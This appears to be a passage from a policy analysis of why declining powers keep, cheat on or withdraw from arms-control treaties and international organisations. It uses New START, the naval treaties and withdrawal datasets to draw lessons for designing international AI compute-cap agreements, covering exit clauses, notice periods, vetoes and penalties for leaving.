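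New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. Equal limits favored Russia, which had about a fifth of America's output. Both countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the warhead limit. The US State Department later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024, but it could not be sure without inspections.

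The war in Ukraine explains Russia's 2023 suspension of New START better than economic decline does, although Russia's share of world output at market exchange rates fell from about 3% in 2013 to about 2% in 2023. Putin objected to letting Americans inspect nuclear bases while Washington was helping Ukraine attack some of them. He gave up inspections, which exposed his forces, but said he would still observe the treaty's numerical limits, which also applied to American forces.

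New START expired in February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, but Putin offered to keep respecting its main limits while they negotiated a replacement. Trump turned the offer down and did not try to negotiate a follow-on treaty before the expiry, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The two sides reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that by August Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

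The United States says a new agreement must include China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China is catching up and has little reason to accept limits that would keep it behind. Trump says Beijing has asked whether he would first cut the American arsenal by 2,000 weapons. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, offers another explanation in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), saying that Washington wanted to be free to use its spare capacity to deploy more warheads. Sputnik is Russian state media, but the two explanations are compatible, since extra warheads would also help the United States face two large nuclear rivals at once.

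On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. It also had no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that it would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In a small change, Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it joins any talks. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits American or Russian strategic weapons, and the three governments are not negotiating one.

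### Comparing the cases

The table treats the end of the INF Treaty as two cases, because Russia and the United States defected for different reasons. Neither side defected by allowing New START to expire, but the American refusal to keep the treaty's limits is still useful for comparison.

| State and treaty | Was it falling? | Effect of the treaty on its position | What it did | Other explanations |
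|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Washington, 1922 | Yes | Slowed the fall | Signed and complied | Slump, war debt |
| Japan, Washington and London, 1934 | Expected to fall at sea, but its economy was gaining | Allowed some decline but capped the American fleet | Cheated, then withdrew | Status, naval politics |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons, from 1971 | Not at first | Little effect | Cheated | No inspections, military secrecy |
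| Soviet Union, INF, START and CFE, 1987–1991 | Yes | Slowed the nuclear decline but required larger conventional cuts | Signed and accepted inspectors | Gorbachev's reforms |
| United States, ABM, 2002 | No | Held back its lead | Withdrew | North Korea and Iran |
| Russia, INF, late 2000s | No, recovering | Barred weapons its neighbours could build | Cheated | Military modernisation |
| United States, INF, 2019 | Yes, relative to China | Sped up the fall, since China was not bound | Withdrew | Russian cheating |
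| Russia, CFE, 2007 | No, recovering from an earlier fall | No longer protected it | Suspended, later withdrew | Aims in Georgia and Moldova |
| Russia, New START, 2023 | Yes, at market exchange rates | Preserved equality with America | Blocked inspections and promised to keep the limit | War in Ukraine |
| United States, New START, 2026 | Yes, relative to China | Limited it but not China | Let the limits lapse | Wish to deploy more warheads |

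Decline by itself predicts defection poorly in these cases. Five of the seven defections began when the state's economy was steady or gaining on its rival's. The treaty's effect on the state's position explains the cases better. Britain and the Soviet Union kept treaties that restrained a stronger rival, and Russia at least offered to keep the New START limits. The United States, declining relative to China, twice gave up limits that did not bind China. Japan is the clearest exception, because it abandoned a treaty that was protecting it.

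This evidence is thin. The cases are famous, and people remember treaties that collapsed better than treaties that members quietly kept. Only four countries are involved if Russia counts as the Soviet Union's successor, and several of their decisions were reactions to one another. Knowing that a state left a treaty also makes it easy to conclude that the treaty had stopped protecting it. If Russia's conduct under New START counts as a plain violation, two of the four states whose treaties restrained a stronger rival defected. The cases show that declining powers sometimes accept limits and honour them for years, but not how often they do so.

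### Which treaties an AI cap would resemble

A cap on training runs would resemble the naval treaties in some ways and the Biological Weapons Convention in others. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines an agreement that limits the computing power used to train any one AI model. The largest data centres, like battleships, are expensive, few and hard to hide. Hall argues that naval limits succeeded partly because inspectors could measure warships and navies could not build them quickly or convert them from other uses.

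AI hardware differs on the last two points. A battleship took about three years to build, while the fastest major data centre so far took about four months. Chips can also switch between permitted and forbidden work, like the fermenters in a Soviet drug factory, whose owners could plausibly claim a peaceful purpose. Research on better algorithms would be even harder to monitor, because it may leave nothing visible from outside.

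Limits also push competition into whatever they do not cover. After 1922 the naval powers competed in cruisers of just under 10,000 tons, the largest warships exempt from the rules for battleships. A cap on training runs would similarly leave developers free to look for better algorithms and, as Finke notes, better training data. The naval limits did slow technical change, though. Hall points out that a battleship or submarine of 1937 was not radically different from one built fifteen years earlier.

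Verification decides whether a falling state can rely on the cap at all. In the earlier compliance model, where G is the yearly gain from cheating and g the yearly loss after discovery, a member whose cheating would take n years to detect complies when

δⁿ ≥ G / (G + g)

Detailed evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme took roughly 15 years to emerge. With G and g both equal to 2, a delay of 15 years instead of one raises the lowest discount factor at which a member complies from 0.5 to about 0.95. For a member that has declined only inside the treaty, so that g is 0.5, it is about 0.985, and few governments are that patient. Even members whose power was stable would therefore be tempted to break an uninspected AI cap, and a declining member that complied could not tell whether its rivals were doing the same.

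Who joins an agreement matters as much as how it is inspected. Finke considers a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to match the leading members. China's missiles created a similar problem for the INF Treaty, which China had not joined. A cap signed only by the United States and China would be less vulnerable to this problem than the INF Treaty was, because the next competitor is much further behind. It would become more vulnerable as chips spread and more countries learned to train advanced models.

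## What the data on withdrawals show about declining states

Estimating how often declining states leave their agreements requires a list that includes obscure withdrawals and the many members that stayed, not just ten well-known decisions about arms treaties. Inken von Borzyskowski of Oxford University and Felicity Vabulas of Pepperdine University have compiled such a list for international organisations, which they define as bodies with a founding treaty, at least three member states and a permanent secretariat.

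Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, report that states losing power relative to others are more likely to withdraw, but they give no figure for how much more likely. In 2019, using data on 493 organisations and a little under 200 withdrawals since 1945, they had stressed two other causes, which were that a state's preferences had moved away from those of the other members or that the leading member had already left. They added a state's power to the main causes in *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), which used a longer list of cases. That list now has 488 exits from 1914 to 2022, made up of 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions, in which the other members shut a state out, usually after a coup or some other setback to democracy.

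### The size of the effect

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) re-analysed the 2019 data in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*. They looked at every state's membership of every organisation in each year from 1945 to 2014. Of more than 162,000 observations, 188 were withdrawals, or about one in 860. They used a form of logistic regression suited to rare events to estimate how each factor changes the odds of leaving while holding the others constant. Their controls included how far the state's votes at the United Nations differed from those of its fellow members, how democratic the members were, the organisation's size and subject, and how long the state had belonged.

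They measured decline by the yearly change in a state's capabilities, using the data behind the CINC score. The table converts their estimates into odds, assuming the change is in percentage points of world capability.

| Factor | Odds of withdrawal multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's largest economy left the year before | 21 | 7 to 63 |
| The state is fully democratic instead of fully autocratic | 3.3 | 1.3 to 8.5 |
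| The organisation takes binding decisions by majority vote | 2.2 | 1.3 to 3.6 |
| The government moves between left, right and centre | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.8 |
| A party in the country stresses national or ethnic identity | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| The state loses 1 point of world capability in a year | 3.3 | 0.6 to 18 |
| The state loses 0.1 points in a year | 1.13 | 0.95 to 1.3 |

The estimate links decline to a higher chance of withdrawal, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas later reported, but it is uncertain enough that decline might have no effect or make withdrawal slightly less likely. Few states lose a whole point in a year, and a loss of a tenth of a point would raise the odds of withdrawal by only about 13%.

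The two results conflict less than they appear to. The newer list has twice as many withdrawals, which should shrink the standard error by about 30%, just enough for the same estimate to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The newer finding could therefore reflect a modest effect that the older data were too sparse to detect. However, the added years also include the years when Germany, Italy and Japan left the League of Nations, and all three were rearming and gaining power when they left.

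The regression could also understate the effect of decline. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* points out that Western powers are losing weighted votes and control over the institutions they created. A state that loses control of an institution will probably disagree with more of its decisions. If such disagreements lead declining states to withdraw, a regression that holds disagreement constant will miss part of the effect of decline.

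Even so, withdrawal is rare. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* that countries withdrew from an organisation in only 2% of country-years since 1914. At double that rate, a declining state would still withdraw from an organisation in only one year out of 25.

### Leaving as a bargaining tactic

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think most states that leave an organisation, or threaten to, do so in order to change it. A dissatisfied member first tries votes, money and diplomacy. If these fail, it can leave or threaten to leave, to make the other members consider what they would lose without it. A declining state has reason to do this early, because the others will need it less in future, while a rising state can wait.

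Suppose the other members gain 20 from a state's membership today but will gain only 10 from it in ten years. They would concede up to 20 to keep the state now and up to 10 later. If threatening to leave loses the state 5 in goodwill, it can gain up to 15 by making the threat today, but only up to 5 if it waits. A state whose membership will become more valuable to the others should wait. The earlier bargaining models use the same logic, but for war instead of membership.

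There is some evidence for this account. According to Good Authority, about two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments never carried out roughly 90% of their threats to leave. In 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver one another's mail. He won lower costs for the United States, especially relative to China, and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. His threats to leave NATO that year led other members to speed up planned increases in military spending.

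The two-thirds figure depends on judging governments' motives, and a government that simply wants to leave may prefer to say that it is seeking reform. Withdrawals are also a poor measure of how decline affects bargaining, because a successful threat to leave produces no withdrawal, so the data include mainly the threats that failed. If declining states threatened to leave much more often than others and usually got what they wanted, the link between decline and withdrawal would look weak.

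Members of an AI treaty should therefore expect a declining state to threaten to leave well before it does, perhaps several times. They would find these threats harder to interpret than the postal union's members did. Most organisations require six months to a year between notice and departure, which gives the other members time to make an offer to keep the state in. A large data centre can take less time than that to build, so a state could use its notice period to prepare for an AI race while appearing to negotiate.

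### American exits in good times and bad

The United States has often left agreements when it was not in decline. Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 cases between 1945 and 2024 in which the country ended its support for an international agreement or organisation. He finds that these cases were not confined to periods of relative decline, to recent years or to presidents who preferred to act alone.

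Heinkelmann-Wild shows that decline is not necessary for an American exit, while von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that it raises the odds of withdrawal for states in general. These findings are compatible. If decline doubled a country's yearly risk of leaving, and the country were in decline for 30 years out of 80, it would still make 45% of its exits, on average, in the 50 years when it was not declining.

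They also count different things.

| | Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | Heinkelmann-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 198 | The United States |
| What counts as leaving | Formal withdrawal from an organisation with a secretariat | Also leaving a treaty, failing to ratify one or cutting off all funds |
| Cases | 387 from 1914 to 2022 | More than 160 from 1945 to 2024 |
| Main comparison | Members that stayed | Other periods of American history |
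| Meaning of decline | A state's loss of power relative to others | Phases in which the American lead shrank |

The two lists differ greatly in what they count as leaving. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) describes an earlier version of his list with 115 cases, of which 65 involved agreements and 50 involved organisations. The organisations included some that the United States never formally left, such as UNESCO, to which the Obama administration stopped all funding in 2011. Good Authority counts just 18 American withdrawals from formal organisations before 2026, so most of Heinkelmann-Wild's cases would not appear in its list.

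The choice of measure also affects which years count as decline. The American share of world capability fell during much of the Cold War as other countries rebuilt and industrialised. Those years count as decline on a yearly measure, although the United States remained the leading state and few people at the time would have called the 1950s a period of American decline.

Of the 115 cases in the earlier version, 40 date from the Cold War and 75 from the three decades after it, an increase from about 0.9 a year to 2.4. The increase began when the United States had no serious rival. But the United States had also joined many more agreements by then, so it had more to leave, and the data cannot show whether dominance made it more willing to withdraw.

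### Other reasons for leaving

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no systematic link between nationalism and withdrawal, although the press usually explains withdrawals that way. They note that many nationalist and populist governments never leave anything. The re-analysis shows no clear effect either, but it uses a crude measure of nationalism: whether any party in the country stresses national or ethnic identity. A small opposition party counts as much as the president's, so the re-analysis could miss even a large effect of nationalist leaders.

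Changes of government also have no clear effect in the re-analysis, but they fit some cases well. The United States left UNESCO under Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under Trump, returned under Biden and is leaving again under Trump. Every decision except Bush's fits a pattern of Republicans leaving and Democrats returning. Reagan announced the withdrawal in his third year in office, so a measure limited to the year in which the government changed would miss it.

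Researchers disagree about whether powerful organisations drive members away. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild find that states are about twice as likely to leave if a majority can bind them. They report almost four times the risk of withdrawal from organisations with an independent secretariat that monitors members, settles disputes and enforces rules, though their own coefficient implies about 2.7 times. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say they tested the claim in several ways and found no such link. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) acknowledge that Dijkstra and Ghassim (2024) found no link either. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild built their own index of authority because the existing ones covered too few organisations.

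They argue that governments leave when they keep losing votes they cannot block. The United States joined the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) expecting to shape its programme as a major donor, but most of the other members and the staff resisted, and the United States left in the mid-1990s. They also argue that democracies are more sensitive to such defeats because voters can punish a government for accepting them. If they are right, an AI agency that decided by majority vote would be more likely to lose the United States than China. But this applies only to open withdrawal, because an autocracy that disliked a decision could stay and ignore it, which would not appear in the data as an exit.

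In the re-analysis, the departure of the largest member had the biggest effect on whether other members withdrew. After Britain left UNIDO in 2012, eight more countries followed by 2017, including France, Belgium and New Zealand. They may have been copying Britain or may have shared its complaints. Either way, a declining state that had never considered leaving an AI treaty might leave once the United States or China had gone.

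Some states leave for more ordinary reasons. Canada left three organisations in the early 2010s to save money, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission after failing for years to overturn the commission's ban on commercial whaling.

### The 66 American exits of 2026

On January 7, 2026, Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from 66 international bodies. The withdrawal was smaller than it sounds. About half were parts of the United Nations, and some of these, such as the UN University, do not have states as members, so the United States could not leave them. Many of the rest were forums, coalitions and funds. Only six met von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's definition of a formal organisation, and the United States belongs to about 90 of those. The six include the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group.

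Six withdrawals would still be a record, because the United States had never left more than two such organisations in a year. It had left only 18 since its first withdrawal in 1919. As of late May 2026, Good Authority still treated all six as announcements that Trump might not carry out. The waiting periods range from six months to a year, so any withdrawals for which Washington gave prompt notice would take effect between July 2026 and January 2027. The withdrawal from UNESCO, which Trump announced separately in 2025, is due to take effect on December 31, 2026. The United States has already left the World Health Organization.

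The announcement is a useful test of the bargaining account because it came from a leading state that was losing ground to China. Good Authority's *Trump plans to pull the U.S. out of dozens of organizations*, published days later, interpreted it as part of a long history of powerful countries using withdrawal for leverage. But a state that wanted to use its leverage before losing it would threaten to leave the organisations that mattered most to it. Trump stayed in the United Nations, NATO and the World Bank, where American influence is greatest, and chose to leave small bodies where the United States had little influence.

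The way the administration made the decision also looks unlike bargaining. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every US membership in an international organisation, to recommend which ones to end. A government seeking reform would more likely have listed its demands. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that Trump wanted to show voters he was acting against government waste and "woke" policies. They also note that American positions have moved away from those of most other countries, which fits their finding about diverging preferences.

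The episode gives only weak support to the idea that decline leads to withdrawal. The timing fits, but the choice of organisations suggests that the motives were domestic politics and a dislike of bodies Washington could not control. The second Trump administration might have left the same organisations even if China's economy had been half as large.

### What leaving costs

Withdrawal damages a state's relations mainly with the members it leaves behind. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt studied 2,579 multilateral treaties that states ratified between 1945 and 2010. He selected the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave, and compared how often fellow members and outsiders joined new agreements with that state before and after it left. Fellow members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it over the next seven years, while outsiders did not react the same way.

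This comparison controls for anything that made all countries less willing to deal with the departing country. It would still mislead if that country's relations with fellow members had already begun to worsen for other reasons. Schmidt found that prominent exits had larger effects, and that exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. An AI treaty would probably be prominent and would concern both security and the economy.

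But a loss of 7.9% would not deter a state with much to gain. In the earlier treaty example, a member receives 3 a year from compliance. If it also received 3 a year from other agreements with the same partners, and leaving reduced that by 7.9%, it would lose another 0.24 a year. That might be enough to keep a nearly indifferent state in the treaty, but not one that expected to gain 1 a year from an open race.

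Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) find in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* that countries that leave organisations get worse ratings for political risk, lose investors' confidence and are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Direct material losses are small on average, at least for the economic organisations they examined. They say this is partly because states tend to leave organisations they can replace or do without.

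A state that withdraws may also lose influence to a rival. IGCC's *Five questions on America's withdrawal from international organizations* describes how China gains a say over international rules by giving UN bodies money, staff and steady attention. Biden brought the United States back into UNESCO in 2023 partly to stop China from shaping the agency's standards unopposed. A declining leading power that leaves an AI organisation could therefore speed up its own loss of influence.

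About half of the states that withdraw eventually return, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, although their 2024 paper put the share at 40%. States return for reasons that include reform of the organisation, a new government at home and realising that leaving was a mistake. The Netherlands returned to the whaling commission after three years and Iceland after ten, but the United States took about twenty years to return to UNESCO after Reagan decided to leave.

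### What happens to the organisation

Most organisations survive a withdrawal. In their 2024 paper, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, 136 of which died. They found no clear increase in the risk of death after one or several members left. But the departure of a founding member multiplied the risk in the following year by about five, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 20. That estimate probably depends on a few deaths.

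Most surprisingly, they find that organisations seem less likely to die after an economically powerful member leaves. They suggest that such an exit may prompt reforms or unite the remaining members. The evidence that the risk falls is weaker than it looks. The estimated risk is effectively zero, which almost certainly means that no organisation died in the year after such an exit. But only about 0.7% of organisations die in any year, so fewer than one death would be expected after roughly 100 such exits even if the exits had no effect. They report mostly similar results over longer periods.

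Survival is also a low standard, because an organisation can keep meeting after it has stopped achieving much. Heinkelmann-Wild applied a stricter test to his 115 American cases. He asked whether the other states stayed, kept funding the institution or publicly supporting its rules, and went on meeting for the next ten years. About 65% of the institutions passed, with organisations (80%) doing better than agreements (55%). An institution was 29 percentage points less likely to pass if the United States was essential to solving the problem, or tried to undermine the institution from outside.

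An AI treaty would be in the weaker group on both counts if it had no organisation behind it and the United States left. Most new AI computing power goes to the United States, so the other members could hardly limit dangerous training without US participation. They might still share safety tests or warn one another of accidents. After the United States announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization, the remaining members agreed on a pandemic treaty, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think might have been impossible if the United States had taken part in the negotiations.

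### From timber and zinc to AI

Organisations for timber and zinc are a poor guide to what states would do in an AI treaty. Governments have withdrawn from only 17% of the organisations in the data, and they tend to leave those they can do without, so past exits have done them little harm. Leaving an organisation that members depend on for access to the best AI models might do far more harm, which would make exits rarer. But the gain could also be far larger if leaving freed a state to seek a decisive strategic advantage.

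Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas' list would leave out many AI agreements. It excludes New START because that treaty had no permanent headquarters, and it would exclude a simple cap on training runs for the same reason. The few arms treaties in the previous section are better evidence of what governments do when their security is at stake.

AI could also make states decline faster than they have in the past. Past shifts in power have mostly been slow, so the data contain few examples of a state losing a full point of world capability in a year, and the estimate for such a loss is very uncertain. If a country did decline that fast, there would be almost no historical evidence on how much likelier it was to leave.

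The data also omit obstruction by states that remain members, such as the American blockade of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body and late American payments to the United Nations. Members of a jointly owned AI project would have strong reasons to stay, so a researcher who counted only exits might conclude that they were causing no trouble.

Returning to an AI treaty would also be more complicated than rejoining UNESCO, where a country pays its dues and takes its seat. A country that returned after ten years might have trained models outside the rules, and the other members would have to decide whether to let it keep them.

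## Treaty terms and safeguards meant to survive a shift in power

Governments can decide how a member may leave an AI treaty, and what it loses by leaving, before anyone knows which member will want to leave. They can also use vetoes, promises or payments to make staying more valuable. A declining state needs terms that still hold after it has lost most of its bargaining power, but many safeguards depend on the goodwill of the state that is gaining power.

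### When a treaty says nothing about leaving

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state leave a treaty in the way the text allows, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no provision for withdrawal, a state may not leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A state withdrawing on either of these grounds must give twelve months' notice.

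According to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties*, this wording was a compromise. Humphrey Waldock, who prepared an earlier draft for the UN's International Law Commission, had wanted to list the kinds of treaties that states could leave, including trade agreements, alliances and the founding treaties of international organisations. He thought disarmament treaties should bind indefinitely. By his standard, a member could withdraw from a jointly owned AI project but probably not from a cap on training runs. The commission did not adopt his lists, so lawyers could argue for or against a right to leave.

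North Korea tested the default rule for treaties without an exit clause in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no state can leave the covenant, and the UN Secretary-General considered that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. Helfer explains that a state that stops complying after an invalid exit is still a party and may be in breach. Remaining legally bound would deter a declining state from defecting only if the other members punished violators more severely than outsiders.

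A declining state might instead argue that its decline has released it from the treaty. The Vienna Convention allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. Governments that sign an AI treaty now could hardly say later that they never expected AI to shift power. The International Court of Justice also applied the rule strictly in 1997, when it rejected Hungary's attempt to get out of a communist-era dam treaty. Finke thinks the argument might succeed if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members, but governments can foresee that too.

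### Fixed terms and notice periods

Most arms treaties avoid these disputes by including an exit clause. The table draws on Finke's survey but corrects the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period from six months to three.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice | Who has given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936 at least | Two years, no reason needed | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea, twice |
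| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| New START | Ten years, with one extension of up to five | Three months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |

The four post-1945 arms treaties in the table require a departing state to explain which "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. This requirement hardly limits a declining power, because each government judges its own interests and could cite a rival's progress in AI. But the departing state has to give its reasons in public, and the other members get time to respond. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in 2003, it said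 it had to give only one more day's notice.

A state that can easily leave a treaty may still stay in and cheat. The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice, but it stayed and cheated because it expected to get away with it.

A fixed term is another way to deal with an uncertain future. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) that states unsure how an agreement will divide the gains can sign it for a limited period and renegotiate when they know more. Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany and Italy, which were giving up the right to build nuclear weapons, wanted a trial period before committing permanently. The members made the treaty permanent after 25 years.

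A short first term followed by renegotiation works best when nobody knows who will lose ground. A state that expects to decline will be weaker when the renegotiation comes, so it may prefer a long first term if the treaty protects it. In the American-lead scenario used earlier, China's share of world output falls from about 17% to 13% in five years, and to 2% in 25 years. A Chinese government that expected this would want either favourable terms that lasted or a renegotiation very soon.

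Finke proposes a first term of five years for an AI agreement among China and the NATO countries. During that term, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would have to agree to those conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He leaves the conditions until later because experts do not yet agree on what would make further development safe, and because governments would resist letting an outside body decide for them.

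The limits would apparently lapse if the members agreed on nothing. This is the weak point, because a leader that wanted to race could reject every proposal and wait, without giving notice or citing an extraordinary event. New START ended in a similar way. A declining state protected by the cap would want the limits to continue until everyone agreed to change them, but the leader might then refuse to sign. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took a middle course by letting its members choose by majority vote between an indefinite extension and a fixed one. Letting the treaty expire was not an option.

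Finke acknowledges that a known expiry date has another drawback, because developers can prepare for it. They could build data centres in the fifth year and start training on the first day after the limits ended. A declining member that saw this would have to build too, or leave early.

Finke recommends that members give four months' notice to withdraw during the term. The fastest large data centre took about that long to build, so a longer notice period could keep members bound by the treaty while a newly equipped outsider overtook them. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause.

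But a member that wants to race could use the same four months to build, so the others would have to notice the construction and match it at once to prevent a head start.

### A treaty that is hard to leave

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Members would place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) in monitored facilities.

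| | Finke's proposal | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, then agreed conditions, an extension or an end | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
| Notice | Four months | Twelve months |
| What a departing state keeps | Its chips and data centres | No large chip clusters or advanced chipmaking equipment |
| What it risks afterwards | Mainly its reputation | Sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack if it pursues superintelligence |

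The difference arises because Finke worries that members will be unable to respond to an outsider, while Scher and colleagues worry that the departing state will itself build superintelligence. Their draft therefore makes being outside the treaty very unattractive. In the earlier compliance model, a member whose benefits have shrunk stays reliable if leaving would hurt it enough, and losing all its AI infrastructure would do it great harm.

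It is hard to see a great power surrendering its chips. A government that wanted to race would refuse, and one willing to comply would have little reason to leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions failed to stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Forcing the United States or China to give up its chips would be far more dangerous.

The draft's enforcement rules have a similar weakness. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously before inspectors could visit a suspected secret site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely partly on American and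 Chinese intelligence agencies to compensate for blocked inspections. They would also let any member take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The council would review the action afterwards. A declining power could exaggerate its evidence to justify sabotaging a rival, then veto any finding against itself.

### Vetoes and exit rights

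States that expect to be outvoted often ask for an exit clause before they join. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans describe these clauses as insurance for such members. In their model, a majority can change an organisation's policies to benefit itself at a weaker member's expense, but only up to the point where that member would rather leave.

Suppose a weak member gains 10 units of benefit from belonging. If it has a veto, the majority can take nothing from it. If it has no veto but can leave freely, the majority can take up to 10. If it would lose a further 5 by leaving, the majority can take up to 15. The weak member may never need to threaten to leave, because the majority knows how much it can take before the member would go.

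The founding treaties of international organisations fit this account. The Loop reports that 41% of organisations that decide unanimously have an exit clause, compared with 57% of those that decide by majority with one vote per state and 77% of those with weighted votes. When the founders of the International Monetary Fund gave rich countries more votes in 1944, an adviser to the US State Department noted that small countries' freedom to leave would restrain the large ones. These percentages do not prove that exit clauses persuaded anyone to join, since organisations with weighted votes also differ in other ways, and many are banks or funds whose members have money to withdraw.

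A veto and a right to leave may protect a state equally well when it joins, but not as it declines. The right to leave protects a state less as its prospects outside get worse. Suppose joining a joint AI project makes a state better off by 10 units. At first, the majority could take up to 10 from it before it left. If the state then let its own laboratories close, leaving might put it 10 below where it started, and the majority could take up to 20. A veto would still protect it completely, as long as the other members respected the rules. Declining members of a joint project should therefore value a veto more than the right to leave, and they would need to obtain it early. By contrast, the votes of Intelsat's founders shrank along with their use of the network.

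But a veto also lets a declining power obstruct an institution's work, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. The Loop describes declining Western powers using vetoes and exit clauses to extort concessions or sabotage organisations. *How Negative Institutional Power Moderates Contestation* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck, 2024) argues, more optimistically, that dissatisfied powers contest an institution more moderately if they can block its decisions. Without a veto, a state may have to leave or found a rival body to get the protection that a veto would give it from inside. Both views can be true, because a blocked budget is disruptive but less damaging than losing the member.

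The Loop suggests giving both declining and rising powers special vetoes or senior posts, and penalizing powerful members that leave. The penalty would be harder to negotiate, since powerful states are best able to refuse it.

In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the American and Chinese vetoes do not depend on economic weight, so whichever country lost power would keep its veto. Other members, such as Japan or Britain, would have no veto. The Executive Council could amend the treaty without their votes, and they could leave only by giving up their large chip clusters, which would make withdrawal impractical. American and Chinese influence, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions are meant to bring such countries in.

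Daßler and colleagues warned in their working paper that an exit clause might eventually lead to more withdrawals if the nature of the cooperation changed. In their later account for The Loop, they reported that an exit clause does not make withdrawal more likely.

### How costly leaving should be

A treaty that is easy to leave is safer to join, but its members' promises are less reliable. A member may want leaving to be easy for itself but hard for everyone else.

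Suppose a treaty is worth 3 a year to a government while its position holds, but −2 a year if its position declines. Leaving is worth 0 if exit is free and −4 if the others impose heavy penalties. Cheating is worth 1 a year if nobody notices and −4 if the others find out.

| | Free exit | Costly exit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of joining with a 40% chance of decline | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Value of joining with a 70% chance of decline | 0.9 | −0.5 |
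| What an honest member does after declining | Leaves | Stays at a loss |
| Chance of detection needed to deter cheating after a decline | 20% | 60% |

If a treaty heavily penalizes members for leaving, the government most likely to decline in power does not join. One that joins and then declines cannot easily leave, so cheating becomes more attractive unless inspectors are very good at detecting it. Such a treaty therefore needs much better verification than one that members can leave freely, which is a problem for AI agreements.

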